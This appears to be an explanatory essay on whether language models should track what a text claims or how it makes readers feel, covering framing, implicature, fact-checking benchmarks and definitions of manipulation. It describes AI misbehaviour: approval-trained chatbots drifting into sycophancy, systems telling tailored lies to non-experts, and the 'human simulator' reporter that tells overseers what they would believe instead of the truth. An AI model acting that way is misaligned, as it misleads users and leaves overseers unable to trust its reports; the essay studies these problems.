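# Should language models track how text makes readers feel or what it literally claims?

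## What it means to track a text's claims or its effect on readers

Companies can train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work out what a text claims and to predict how a person will react to it. These skills differ because a writer can change how readers feel and what they decide without changing the facts. People disagree about whether models should learn to predict readers' reactions, since the ability could help them write considerately and notice manipulation, but could also help them persuade.

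Suppose a hospital drafts three versions of a leaflet about an operation. The survival version reads, "Of 100 people who have this operation, 90 are alive after five years." The death version reads, "Of 100 people who have this operation, 10 are dead after five years." The family version reads, "Ten families in every hundred lose someone they love." The survival and death versions resemble a classic problem in decision research, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) restates with 100 surgery patients, described either as 90 living or as 10 dying.

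### Said, implied and felt

| Version | Said | Implied | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 of 100 patients are alive after five years | The operation is a good bet | Relief, confidence |
| Death | 10 of 100 patients are dead after five years | The operation is dangerous | Fear |
| Family | Ten families in every hundred lose someone they love | Your family could be one of them | Dread, perhaps guilt towards relatives |

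The "said" column holds literal claims, which are statements that a text makes outright and that someone can check. The survival and death versions match in this column. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call two descriptions logically equivalent when each entails the other, and a patient who is not alive after five years is dead. This equivalence holds only if both figures are exact, because a number can also mean "at least" that number, as Fisher (2020) points out in *Meaning and framing*. If at least 90 patients are alive, it could be that nobody died, and if at least 10 are dead, it could be that everybody did.

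The family version makes a different claim. It drops the five years and the operation, and it adds that everyone who dies leaves a loving family behind. Some patients have no family, and two patients may share one. A framing effect is a difference in readers' responses to two texts that make the same literal claims. The survival and death versions can produce one, but a reader upset by the family version may be responding to its different claim.

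The "implied" column holds implicatures. The philosopher H. P. Grice, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* surveys, separated what speakers say from what they mean by saying it. If Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work," he will conclude that she is not going, though she has said nothing about the party. If she knows that she is going, she has misled him without lying. Grice counted as implicatures only what the speaker means to get across. Readers of a leaflet seldom know what its writer meant, so for written texts it is more useful to count any unstated conclusion that the text leads a reader to draw.

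A writer can usually cancel an implicature and keep the claim. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. Similarly, the hospital could add "which is fewer than with any other treatment" to the survival version of its leaflet. This would remove the suggestion that the treatment is a good choice without changing the survival figure. But the hospital could not add "and nobody died" without contradiction, because it follows from the claim that ten people died.

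Fisher traces suggestions of this sort to a hidden point of comparison, an idea that McKenzie and others developed. Listeners who hear that a basketball player "made 60%" of his shots think that he scores relatively often, while those who hear that he "missed 40%" think that he misses relatively often, though both phrases describe the same record. Similarly, a speaker who says "90 are alive" suggests that survival is higher than expected. McKenzie and colleagues note that people in experiments rate a treatment more highly when they read its survival figure, and conclude that logically equivalent sentences can carry different information relevant to a choice.

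What readers feel is an effect of a text, not part of its content. A doctor can urge a patient to have an operation by saying "I urge you to have it", but she cannot persuade him by saying "I hereby persuade you". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* classes persuading as a perlocution, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for the effects at which speech characteristically aims. An affective response, such as fear or relief, likewise happens in the reader. It is neither true nor false, though it can fit the facts badly, as when a tiny risk causes terror. It also depends on small choices of wording. *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) compares a doctor who tells a patient "You should make some lifestyle changes" with one who mentions adjustments that could benefit the patient's health. The two doctors give the same advice with different emotional impact.

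Asking whether models should track feelings or literal claims leaves out what a text implies, where some of the worst errors occur. Suppose a leaflet accurately states the five-year survival rate for patients who have an operation, but 95 of 100 similar patients who decline it are alive after five years, which is at least as high a rate. A patient who reads the leaflet will probably conclude that the operation improves her chances, which is false. A model that checks only literal claims will miss this error, as will a model that predicts only that readers will feel reassured.

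### Predicting a response and aiming at one

Claim tracking is a map from a text to a list of checkable statements, each with a verdict:

text → {(statement, true or false), …}

The survival version of the leaflet makes one claim, and the hospital's records show whether it is true. The list of claims doesn't depend on the reader, so two people who check the same leaflet should arrive at the same list.

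Reader modelling takes one more input:

(text, reader) → predicted response

A reader's response includes what they will feel, believe or do, and a careful forecast gives a probability for each. If an anxious seventy-year-old patient reads the death version, a model might predict that the patient will feel afraid, overestimate the risk and refuse treatment. A surgeon reading the same page would react differently. Testing such a forecast requires observing readers.

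Both reader modelling and claim tracking can capture implicature. Reader modelling covers beliefs, so a good reader model should predict that readers will falsely conclude that the operation improves a patient's chances. Claim tracking can test that conclusion once someone has written it out as a sentence, but it cannot predict on its own that readers will draw it.

Predicting what a reader will feel is also different from recognising an emotion that the text expresses. The death version of the leaflet expresses no emotion but may still frighten people. Tint and colleagues built a test in which one model writes, for example, a poem that conveys sadness without mentioning it, and another model picks the conveyed emotion from a list. The test separates the ability to convey an emotion from the ability to recognise one, but neither model has to predict what a person will feel after reading.

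Choosing words to produce a response is different again, because it is an aim. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's shopping example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. A man shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout, the two lists are identical. If the basket had not matched the lists, the detective would have needed to correct his list, while the shopper would have needed to change what was in his basket.

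If someone forecasts that the death version of the leaflet will frighten most patients and the patients stay calm, the forecast was wrong. A writer who wants to frighten patients can use the same forecast to choose her wording, and if they stay calm, she rewrites the leaflet. The forecasting is the same in both cases, but the writer adds a target response and searches possible wordings for the one whose predicted response is closest to it.

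Requiring every claim to be true does not remove this freedom, since the survival and death versions are both true. Not every target is sinister. A hospital might look for the wording that brings patients' own estimates of the risk closest to ten in a hundred. It might also print both figures, the remedy that *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends.

### How training turns a prediction into a target

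A language model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it passages of text, compares its guess at each next word (or piece of a word) with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. Over an enormous quantity of text, the model learns to write fluently and picks up the habits of the people who wrote the text. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that these habits include manipulative ones.

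The next stage is post-training, which *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes as the fine-tuning that firms do to shape the behaviour of a model they have already built. One common tool is a reward model, which scores candidate replies. To make one, developers can collect pairs of replies to the same question, ask people which they prefer, and train the reward model to score the preferred reply higher. They can then have the language model write several replies and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model on the scores so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

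If a patient asks a chatbot about an operation, one candidate reply might give the survival rate and another the death rate. If the people whose comparisons trained the reward model liked reassurance, it will probably score the survival reply higher. The score predicts only whether readers will approve, which is a narrow kind of reader modelling. When developers train the language model to raise that score, predicted approval becomes its target. The chatbot may end up reassuring everyone, even though no developer wanted that. If the reward model scored accuracy instead, the same training would push the chatbot towards accuracy.

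Carroll and colleagues also distinguish a system's incentive to influence people from its intent to do so. A system has the incentive if influencing people would increase the reward it receives in training, but it may never act on it, for instance because it had too little data or training. They speak of intent only when the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about minds. Evidence that a model can predict fear therefore does not show that its training rewards frightening people, and even if training does reward this, the model may not frighten anyone.

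### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Writers on AI use "persuasion" in two senses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In this sense, manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. Simon reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which makes manipulation its opposite. The broad sense is more practical here, because an experiment that measures how far readers changed their minds does not usually show how the change came about.

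Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might give her the survival version because it will calm her. One version of the first view, close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), treats manipulation as hidden influence, so he manipulates her if she does not notice how the wording affects her. If manipulation is trickery, whether he manipulates her depends on whether her confidence is misplaced. If it is pressure, he is innocent, though he would be less so if he gave her the family version and asked how her children would cope. Each view has awkward cases. Nagging, for example, can seem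 manipulative even though it is neither hidden nor a trick.

Any wording will have some effect on a reader, but choosing the wording for that effect needs its own justification. The surgeon might protest that he has to put the figure one way or the other, and that even a leaflet with both figures has to put one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door.

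Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. Partly because of this mixing, researchers often count manipulative cues, which are features of a message that they treat as signs of manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Cues are easier to find than harm to someone's reasoning, but finding a cue does not prove that such harm occurred.

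Definitions also differ on whether manipulation has to harm anyone. The philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition requires that the influence typically or probably work against the target's self-interest. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues count subverting someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, a "process harm", and treat any bad result as a separate "outcome harm". On their account, a surgeon who exploits a patient's fears to get her to agree to an operation that saves her life has still manipulated her. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, since much of it merely eases social life. Honest persuasion can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who, for good reasons, persuades another person to give a child a nutritious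 meal, when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

A practical advantage of defining by process when judging language models is that developers can examine a message before anyone acts on it, whereas harm appears only later. Such a definition also separates how a message works from whether its result was good.

### Three positions and four questions

One position is that developers should restrict models to tracking a text's claims, because people can check a claim against the world far more easily than they can check a forecast of someone's feelings. Another is that developers should train models to predict a text's effect on readers, because a model that cannot tell when a text will frighten or mislead readers cannot help writers avoid this or warn readers about it. A third is that developers should withhold this skill, because a forecast that helps a hospital avoid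 frightening its patients would also help a fraudster frighten them.

Four questions of fact divide these positions. The first is whether wording moves readers when the literal claims stay the same. If it hardly does, a model that tracks only claims misses little. The second is how well models predict readers' feelings and detect manipulation. A model that does this poorly does little to protect readers, and is also of little use to a fraudster. The third is whether modelling readers makes a model more persuasive, or whether its persuasive power comes from elsewhere, such as the number of facts it can supply. The case for withholding this skill from models depends heavily on the answer. The fourth is whether training on readers' feelings makes models less accurate by encouraging sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

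## The case for keeping models to what a text claims

People who want models to track only a text's claims point out that records can settle a dispute about a claim, but not about whether a patient leaflet is frightening or soothing. Developers can ask patients how they felt, but the answers may not hold for other patients or slightly different wording.

### How automated fact-checking works

Automated fact-checkers split a text into claims, look for evidence on each one and give a verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used these steps to build a test from questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A language model replied that a call normally costs money and that the number to dial is 119.

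A program splits each sentence of such a reply into statements that make a single point. It replaces pronouns with names and restores missing details such as dates, so that a checker can judge each statement alone. One statement in this reply is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. The program turns the statement into a search query and keeps up to ten pages from a list of accountable sources, such as government sites and newspapers. A checker compares the statement with those pages and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information, as of a stated date. The human checkers found a page stating that ambulance users pay nothing, so they labeled the statement refuted.

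Niwa and colleagues then gave six language models the claims, along with text from the page the human checkers had relied on. The models agreed with the checkers on 65% to 75% of claims. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question, such as the one about the fee, than on claims about side details.

In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) tested SkillCheck, a system that also has to find the evidence. They condensed the guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP into instructions that a model consults as it works. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had said at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. An earlier system accepted this because she had held up a blank notepad, which showed only that she was not using notes. SkillCheck found no source for the quotation and rejected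 the claim.

At best, SkillCheck gave the right verdict on 76.9% of 491 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a collection that supplies a fixed set of documents to search for each claim. When it searched the open web to check other claims, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 63%, depending on the model it used. Right verdicts can also rest on poor evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winner of a contest that counted a verdict only if the system had found adequate evidence for it. The winner scored 0.33 out of 1. Many of the models in these tests were small or old, so newer ones would probably do better.

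Fact-checkers are most reliable when a claim can be checked by arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that tests financial claims by calculating from filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92.

People do not always agree on verdicts either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 300 claims separately and agreed on 78%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students agreed on 73% of 200 claims. Agreement was higher when Niwa and colleagues showed two extra checkers the passages behind 50 of their verdicts, with all the labels matching on 94% of the claims. These tests used different claims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement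 comes from finding the evidence, and a longer search can fix that.

Developers can also see where a fact-checker went wrong. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through a system as it checked 293 claims. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found the sentence that refutes this, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

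The system wrongly gave that label to 34 claims when it searched small collections of documents, and for 33 of them it already had all the necessary evidence. When the researchers made it search full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. It is harder to trace the cause of a wrong forecast of fear in this way, because a frightened patient may not know which words frightened her.

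### Judging a model by the truth of its statements

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose using checks of this kind to govern AI. They worry that systems that choose their statements to achieve a goal, such as a sale, could tell personalised lies to millions of people. They would judge a system by whether its statements are true, regardless of why it makes them or how listeners react.

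One alternative would be to judge a system by the harm it does. Evaluators would have to trace events well beyond the statement, and they would miss people who never realise that a system deceived them. Another alternative would be to require honesty, which Evans and colleagues define as saying only what one believes. But it is unclear what an AI system believes, and if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood.

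Since no system can avoid every error, "Truthful AI" proposes penalising only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system should have been able to recognise as such. Suppose an AI system selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. Evaluators would use everything now known about the hats to judge how likely the claim was to be true, then compare it with what other systems would have said in the same position. The seller was negligent if almost all of them would have been more accurate or would have said that they did not know, but not if all the information available at the time supported the claim.

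This standard restricts what a system says but allows it to predict how listeners will react. The seller could predict that a nervous customer will respond to figures on skin cancer, then quote accurate ones. *Truthful AI* therefore gives stronger support to judging a model's output by its claims than to preventing the model from learning about its readers.

### True statements that mislead

True claims can mislead, as in the leaflet that leaves out how well patients do without the operation. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) counts factually correct content as misleading if it implies something false or unsupported. Its example is a sentence suggesting that John left Marilyn because of a fight, when he had already decided to leave her. Such content can change what people do as well as what they believe, and a standard that covers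 only literal claims does not rule it out.

Evans and colleagues accept this. They want AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they think this standard is too vague to enforce. They suggest that listeners protect themselves by asking more questions. A patient could ask a chatbot how many people survive without the operation, or whether a day of research would change her mind. A truthful system would have to give a true answer or decline, and declining would look suspicious. Asking questions helps only patients who already suspect that something is missing, and nobody can question a printed leaflet.

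Splitting a text into claims can even hide a misleading implication. *SoK* warns that a split may preserve the truth of a text but not its implicatures. "She had the operation and recovered" suggests that the operation worked. Neither "she had the operation" nor "she recovered" suggests this on its own, and both could be true even if the operation did nothing for her.

A defender of claim tracking can reply that a fact-checker should write out the implied claim and check that too. AVeriTeC partly allows for this with a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. But Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second AVeriTeC contest, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with this label. True but irrelevant information can also mislead the models themselves. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer correctly and added true information that did not apply to the question.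 On average, the models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the added information on 29% of questions. One model did so on 73%, and the other five on 16% to 26%.

Claim tracking cannot predict on its own what readers will infer, but that prediction is only part of identifying misleading text. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, found that models could often use a claim and its context to work out how readers would interpret a message. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out. In the leaflet's case, only evidence about patients who declined the operation could show that readers had drawn a false conclusion.

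### Readers and the meaning of a claim

Working out a text's literal claims can also require some knowledge of readers. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "They will update the policy next year", which nobody can check without knowing who "they" are and which policy and year are meant. The paper's method, Claimify, looks for answers in the surrounding text. If it finds none, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts a checker could have verified.

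Evans and colleagues would instead weigh each meaning by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. The statement's score is

score = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …

where each p is the probability that a listener takes the statement in a particular sense, and each a is the accuracy of the statement in that sense, from 0 to 1. If 80% of listeners think of height and 20% of volume, Everest scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The probabilities are forecasts about listeners, so even this standard of truth uses a simple reader model.

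The list of claims can also vary from one check to the next. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of the fact-checker VeriScore produced identical lists for fewer than half of the replies they checked. Still, splitting raised accuracy on all five collections of claims in *CREDENCE* (2026), by 0.2 points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 points on dense scientific ones.

Knowledge of readers also matters when developers train a model to make true claims. Amatya and colleagues studied a reward whose main term is

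S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in a reply and S is the number that evidence supports. A biography with 20 claims, of which 10 have support, earns 10/21, or about 0.48. If the model adds ten true statements that have nothing to do with the question, the reward rises to 20/31, or about 0.65. The full reward also includes a term for relevance, but it made little difference. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of the biographies written by a model trained on this reward. Other models that wrote at length padded their biographies about as often, so the reward failed to discourage filler but may not have caused it. To discourage it, developers would need to score what the reader wanted to know.

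Defenders of claim tracking can accept these objections and still argue that a model should predict what readers will understand and infer, but not how they will feel. To interpret "biggest mountain", a model needs to know how people ordinarily use "biggest", which it can learn without knowing whether a particular reader is anxious. The distinction is harder to maintain for implied claims, because what a patient concludes from a survival rate depends on what she already believes. Even then, a model could predict her conclusion without predicting her feelings. This narrower position is easier to defend against the objections than a ban on all reader modelling.

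### Answers that the reader will accept

A model that can predict what a reader will believe may also output that prediction instead of the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan the AI could follow, a model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. But the footage would also look good if someone had stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera.

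To predict such footage correctly, the model must have inferred that someone would tamper with the camera. Developers could therefore add a part to the model, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people know the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" reports what the model has inferred about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. If the diamond has gone but the footage still shows it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

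The same thing could happen to a medical chatbot. Suppose doctors grade its answers to 100 questions about treatments, but are wrong about four. A chatbot that always gives the true answer scores 96. A chatbot that predicts the doctors' opinions scores 100, so training favours it. If the doctors made no mistakes, both chatbots would score 100, and the grades would not show which kind the developers had built. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines asking a model of the second kind for an important insight. It replies that "your outgroup" causes all problems, because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

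In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one approach, which was to train a reporter whose internal activity is of no use for predicting what a person will believe. Developers could test this by giving that activity to a second model and seeing how well it predicts people's behaviour. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes that group's work on the same problem.

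*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work from 2022 that found unlabelled patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether statements are true. The paper also proposes a method in which developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it each time how good the evaluator is, and later ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. These results suggest that models often contain more knowledge than their answers reveal, but they do not guarantee that a given answer reports it.

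The human simulator problem comes from having people grade a model's answers, so it can arise without any special training on readers. A model that tracks only claims faces it too if people grade its accuracy. A model already taught to predict readers could plausibly become a human simulator more easily, because a simulator has to predict what people will believe. Training models to sound warm has made some of them less accurate, which suggests that the way developers use readers' reactions in training matters a great deal.

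Avoiding reader models altogether would also rule out the test from the center's contest, which relies on a model that predicts people's behaviour. The human simulator problem is therefore a better argument for keeping predictions about readers out of the part of a system that reports facts, and for grading that part against records where possible, than for avoiding such predictions entirely.

### Whose feelings count

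The last argument for keeping models to claims is about respect for readers. Suppose a model predicts that the survival version of the hospital's leaflet will calm 70 of 100 patients and make the other 30 suspect that the hospital is hiding something. The hospital still has to decide whose feelings matter more, because the survival version will lose the trust of those 30, and a version written for them may frighten patients whom the survival version could have reassured. Patients will probably never learn that anyone made this choice.

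A chatbot could avoid the trade-off by wording the facts differently for each patient, but patients would then find it harder to compare what they had read. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system could lie to people who know least about a topic and tell experts the truth, so the experts would never see the lies. One-sided wording could be hidden from experts in the same way. If everyone reads the same plain statement, a surgeon can notice an omission and complain on behalf of all its readers.

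Writing for a predicted feeling can also mean talking down to adults. A hospital that hides an operation's death rate because it would upset a patient has decided for her that staying calm matters more than knowing. She might have wanted the figure to help her decide whether to make a will beforehand. Evans and colleagues discuss the milder case of someone asking an AI system whether a haircut looks good. They suggest that a truthful system can decline to comment on some matters, though for haircuts this works only if it also declines when the haircut is good.

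But flat wording affects readers too. A hospital that states the death rate without predicting how patients will react will still frighten some of them. Plain statistics also favour readers who are calm and comfortable with numbers, so a hospital that refuses to think about feelings is still choosing whose feelings count.

Anticipating how readers will react is compatible with respecting them. A doctor can ask a patient how much she wants to know and then answer truthfully, which takes her feelings into account and leaves the decision with her. A chatbot can do the same. The writer of a printed leaflet cannot ask each reader, so he has to guess how the words will affect them, with or without a model's help.

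## The case for modelling how readers will feel

Supporters of having models predict readers' reactions think it would help writers better predict how a text will affect people. They argue that writers need these predictions in order to be honest as well as helpful, and that the same skill can expose manipulation by others. Most would still forbid a model to exploit the feelings it predicts.

### Honesty depends on what readers conclude

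To deceive someone is to intentionally make them believe something false. A writer can do this with true statements, so an honest writer has to foresee what readers will conclude.

Grice explained how listeners reach conclusions that nobody stated. They assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much relevant information as the occasion needs. When the speaker says less, they look for an explanation. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader reasons that the teacher knows the pupil and what the job requires, so he must be unwilling to write down what he thinks, which is that the pupil is bad at philosophy.

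Patients can reason the same way about the hospital's leaflet. They assume the hospital would mention how well people do without the operation if that mattered, so when the leaflet leaves this out, they conclude that it doesn't matter. The conclusion also depends on the reader. Someone used to brief, formal references might take the teacher's letter as mild praise.

Many people think that deceiving someone with true words is less bad than lying. The philosopher Jennifer Saul examines this view in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her cases, a dying woman asks a visitor whether her son is well. The visitor saw him happy and healthy yesterday but knows that a truck killed him soon afterwards. Many people would rather tell her "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" than "He's fine", although both answers leave her with the same false belief.

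One defence of preferring misleading to lying, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler set out in 1997, is that people are responsible for the inferences they draw. A liar states the falsehood directly, while a misled listener infers it herself and could have asked another question. If this is right, a model that never states a falsehood already meets the more serious duty.

Saul argues that misleading is not generally better than lying. She imagines a man who tries to kill a guest with a peanut allergy by cooking her meal in peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. His careful wording does nothing to excuse him. Saul makes an exception for settings such as courtrooms, where a lawyer's job is to ask the next question. She also accepts that choosing to mislead can reveal something about a person's character, as it might with the dying woman's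 visitor.

Saul's exception does not cover a patient reading a leaflet, because the patient is not cross-examining anyone. If she is right, developers who penalise false statements but tolerate misleading ones leave open an equally bad way to deceive. Her opponents can consistently hold that misleading is a lesser wrong than lying, but it is still a wrong, and avoiding it requires some idea of what readers will infer.

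One objection is that deception has to be deliberate, so a model that cannot predict readers' conclusions cannot deceive them with true words. But the patient would end up with the same false belief even if nobody foresaw it. Evans and colleagues' idea of a negligent falsehood could extend to this case, so that a writer would be at fault for leaving readers with a false impression she should have foreseen.

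The argument so far supports predicting readers' beliefs, which even some defenders of claim tracking accept. Supporters of modelling feelings add that feelings affect beliefs. A frightened patient may read "10 die" and conclude that she will probably be one of them, and a relieved one may stop reading before the page on complications. A model that ignores feelings will predict readers' conclusions poorly if such reactions are common. If they are rare, the honesty argument justifies little beyond predicting what readers infer.

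### What a writer who ignores feeling gets wrong

Predicting how readers will feel helps a writer see which facts they need first. This is clearest in messages that people dread or ignore. Suppose a clinic writes to a patient: "Your biopsy was positive. Histology confirmed a grade 1 carcinoma. Please attend on the 14th." Every word is accurate, but one patient takes "positive" for good news. Another understands "carcinoma" and spends ten days believing that she is dying, because nobody has told her that grade 1 cancers usually grow slowly. A writer who expected her to be afraid would have put that fact next to the diagnosis, along with a number to call.

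Modelling how readers will feel can also help a writer decide what to hold back for the moment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's chatbot Claude should behave, describes someone who wants to talk about a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. A chatbot that gave everyone the odds would be accurate but sometimes cruel. Anthropic advises gently finding out what the person wants to know.

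A rejection letter that gives no reason can mislead applicants, because disappointed people look for a reason and supply their own if they aren't given one. An employer sends 200 applicants the same sentence: "Your application was unsuccessful." The woman who came second decides she was never in the running and gives up on the field. A man who lacked a compulsory licence decides the employer disliked his covering letter, so he rewrites it and applies again. Adding "the standard was exceptionally high, and we hope you will try again" would make both of them feel better, but it would encourage the man to reapply without the licence. It would help more to tell the woman she was one of two finalists and to tell the man he needed the licence.

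The writer of a safety warning may need to cause more fear. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that one of its heaters can catch fire and tells owners that "some units may exhibit thermal irregularities at the connector". Owners aren't alarmed and leave the heater on overnight. "This heater can catch fire. Unplug it now" would frighten them, as it should. But a company that used the same tone for a loose knob would teach its customers to ignore its warnings. To choose the right tone, the writer has to predict how worried readers will be and compare that with how worried they have reason to be.

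Good templates help with these problems, and a clinic doesn't need a language model to avoid the word "positive". But templates suit an average reader, and a chatbot usually answers one person who has just described her own situation.

Some evidence suggests that people like the messages that models write. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies to patients' messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Clinicians wrote some of the replies and an AI system wrote the others, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the author. On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies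 and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher. Satisfaction fell by roughly a tenth of a point when participants were told that an AI had written the reply. More than three-quarters were satisfied whichever author the researchers named.

The AI's replies were longer and more detailed, so the study does not show that predicting feelings caused their advantage. It also did not test whether patients understood the replies or made better decisions. The messages were imaginary, and someone waiting for her own scan result might mind an AI author more.

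Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found a similar pattern in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. People described difficult situations from their own lives, and replies from an AI system made them feel more heard than replies from other people did. They felt less heard, however, if they believed an AI had written the reply. Independent raters found that the AI offered more emotional support and limited its practical suggestions, which is closer to evidence that anticipating the reader's needs made the difference.

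According to these results, the clinic's patients will be slightly happier if it does not mention the AI. But a patient who reads "I'm so sorry you are going through this" will probably conclude that her doctor is sorry, and she will be wrong if the doctor never saw the message. By the supporters' own standard of honesty, the clinic should tell her that an AI wrote it and accept the lower rating.

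### Using a plain restatement to find manipulation

A model that can predict how a text will affect readers can also help them notice when someone is trying to influence their feelings. It could compare the text with a plain version that makes the same claims, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the claims.

Suppose an insurer sends a young father this message: "Last night another young dad went to bed and never woke up. His kids have nothing. Get covered for £20 a month before midnight, or explain to yours why you didn't." A model could examine it in five steps.

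1. List the literal claims. A young father died in his sleep last night, his children have no money, cover costs £20 a month, and the offer ends at midnight.
2. Restate those claims plainly: "A young father died in his sleep last night and left his children no money. Life insurance costs £20 a month. This offer ends at midnight."
3. Predict how the same reader would respond to each version, including what he would feel and whether he would buy.
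4. Subtract one forecast from the other.
5. If the difference is large, put the original phrases back into the plain version one at a time, to find out which of them cause it.

The fourth step can be written as

gap = P(buys | original) − P(buys | plain version)

where each P is the predicted probability that this reader buys the policy. If the model predicts 12% for the original and 4% for the plain version, the gap is 8 percentage points. Suppose that restoring only "or explain to yours why you didn't" raises the forecast from 4% to 10%. That phrase then accounts for 6 of the 8 points. It makes no claim that anyone could check, so a fact-checker would have passed over it.

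Fact-checking still matters because the plain version keeps every claim, true or false. If the offer does not end at midnight, the false deadline will influence readers of both versions equally, so it will not show up in the gap. The procedure also depends entirely on how good the two forecasts are, and researchers have only begun to measure how well models make them.

A large gap between the effect of a text and that of its plain version does not prove manipulation. A eulogy might recall that a woman "had the kettle on before you'd finished knocking". The plain version, "she made tea for visitors promptly", would not move the mourners. Yet the eulogy does not wrong them, because they came to grieve and it helps them do so by reminding them truthfully of what she was like. "Get out, the building's on fire!" also has a far stronger effect than "There is a fire in this building, and occupants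 may leave by the stairs", and using the plain version would do harm.

A second test is therefore needed to check whether the feeling is accurate and relevant. A feeling is accurate if its strength suits the facts, and relevant if it bears on the decision the reader faces. Fear of a burning building is both. The mourners have no decision to make, and their grief suits the loss.

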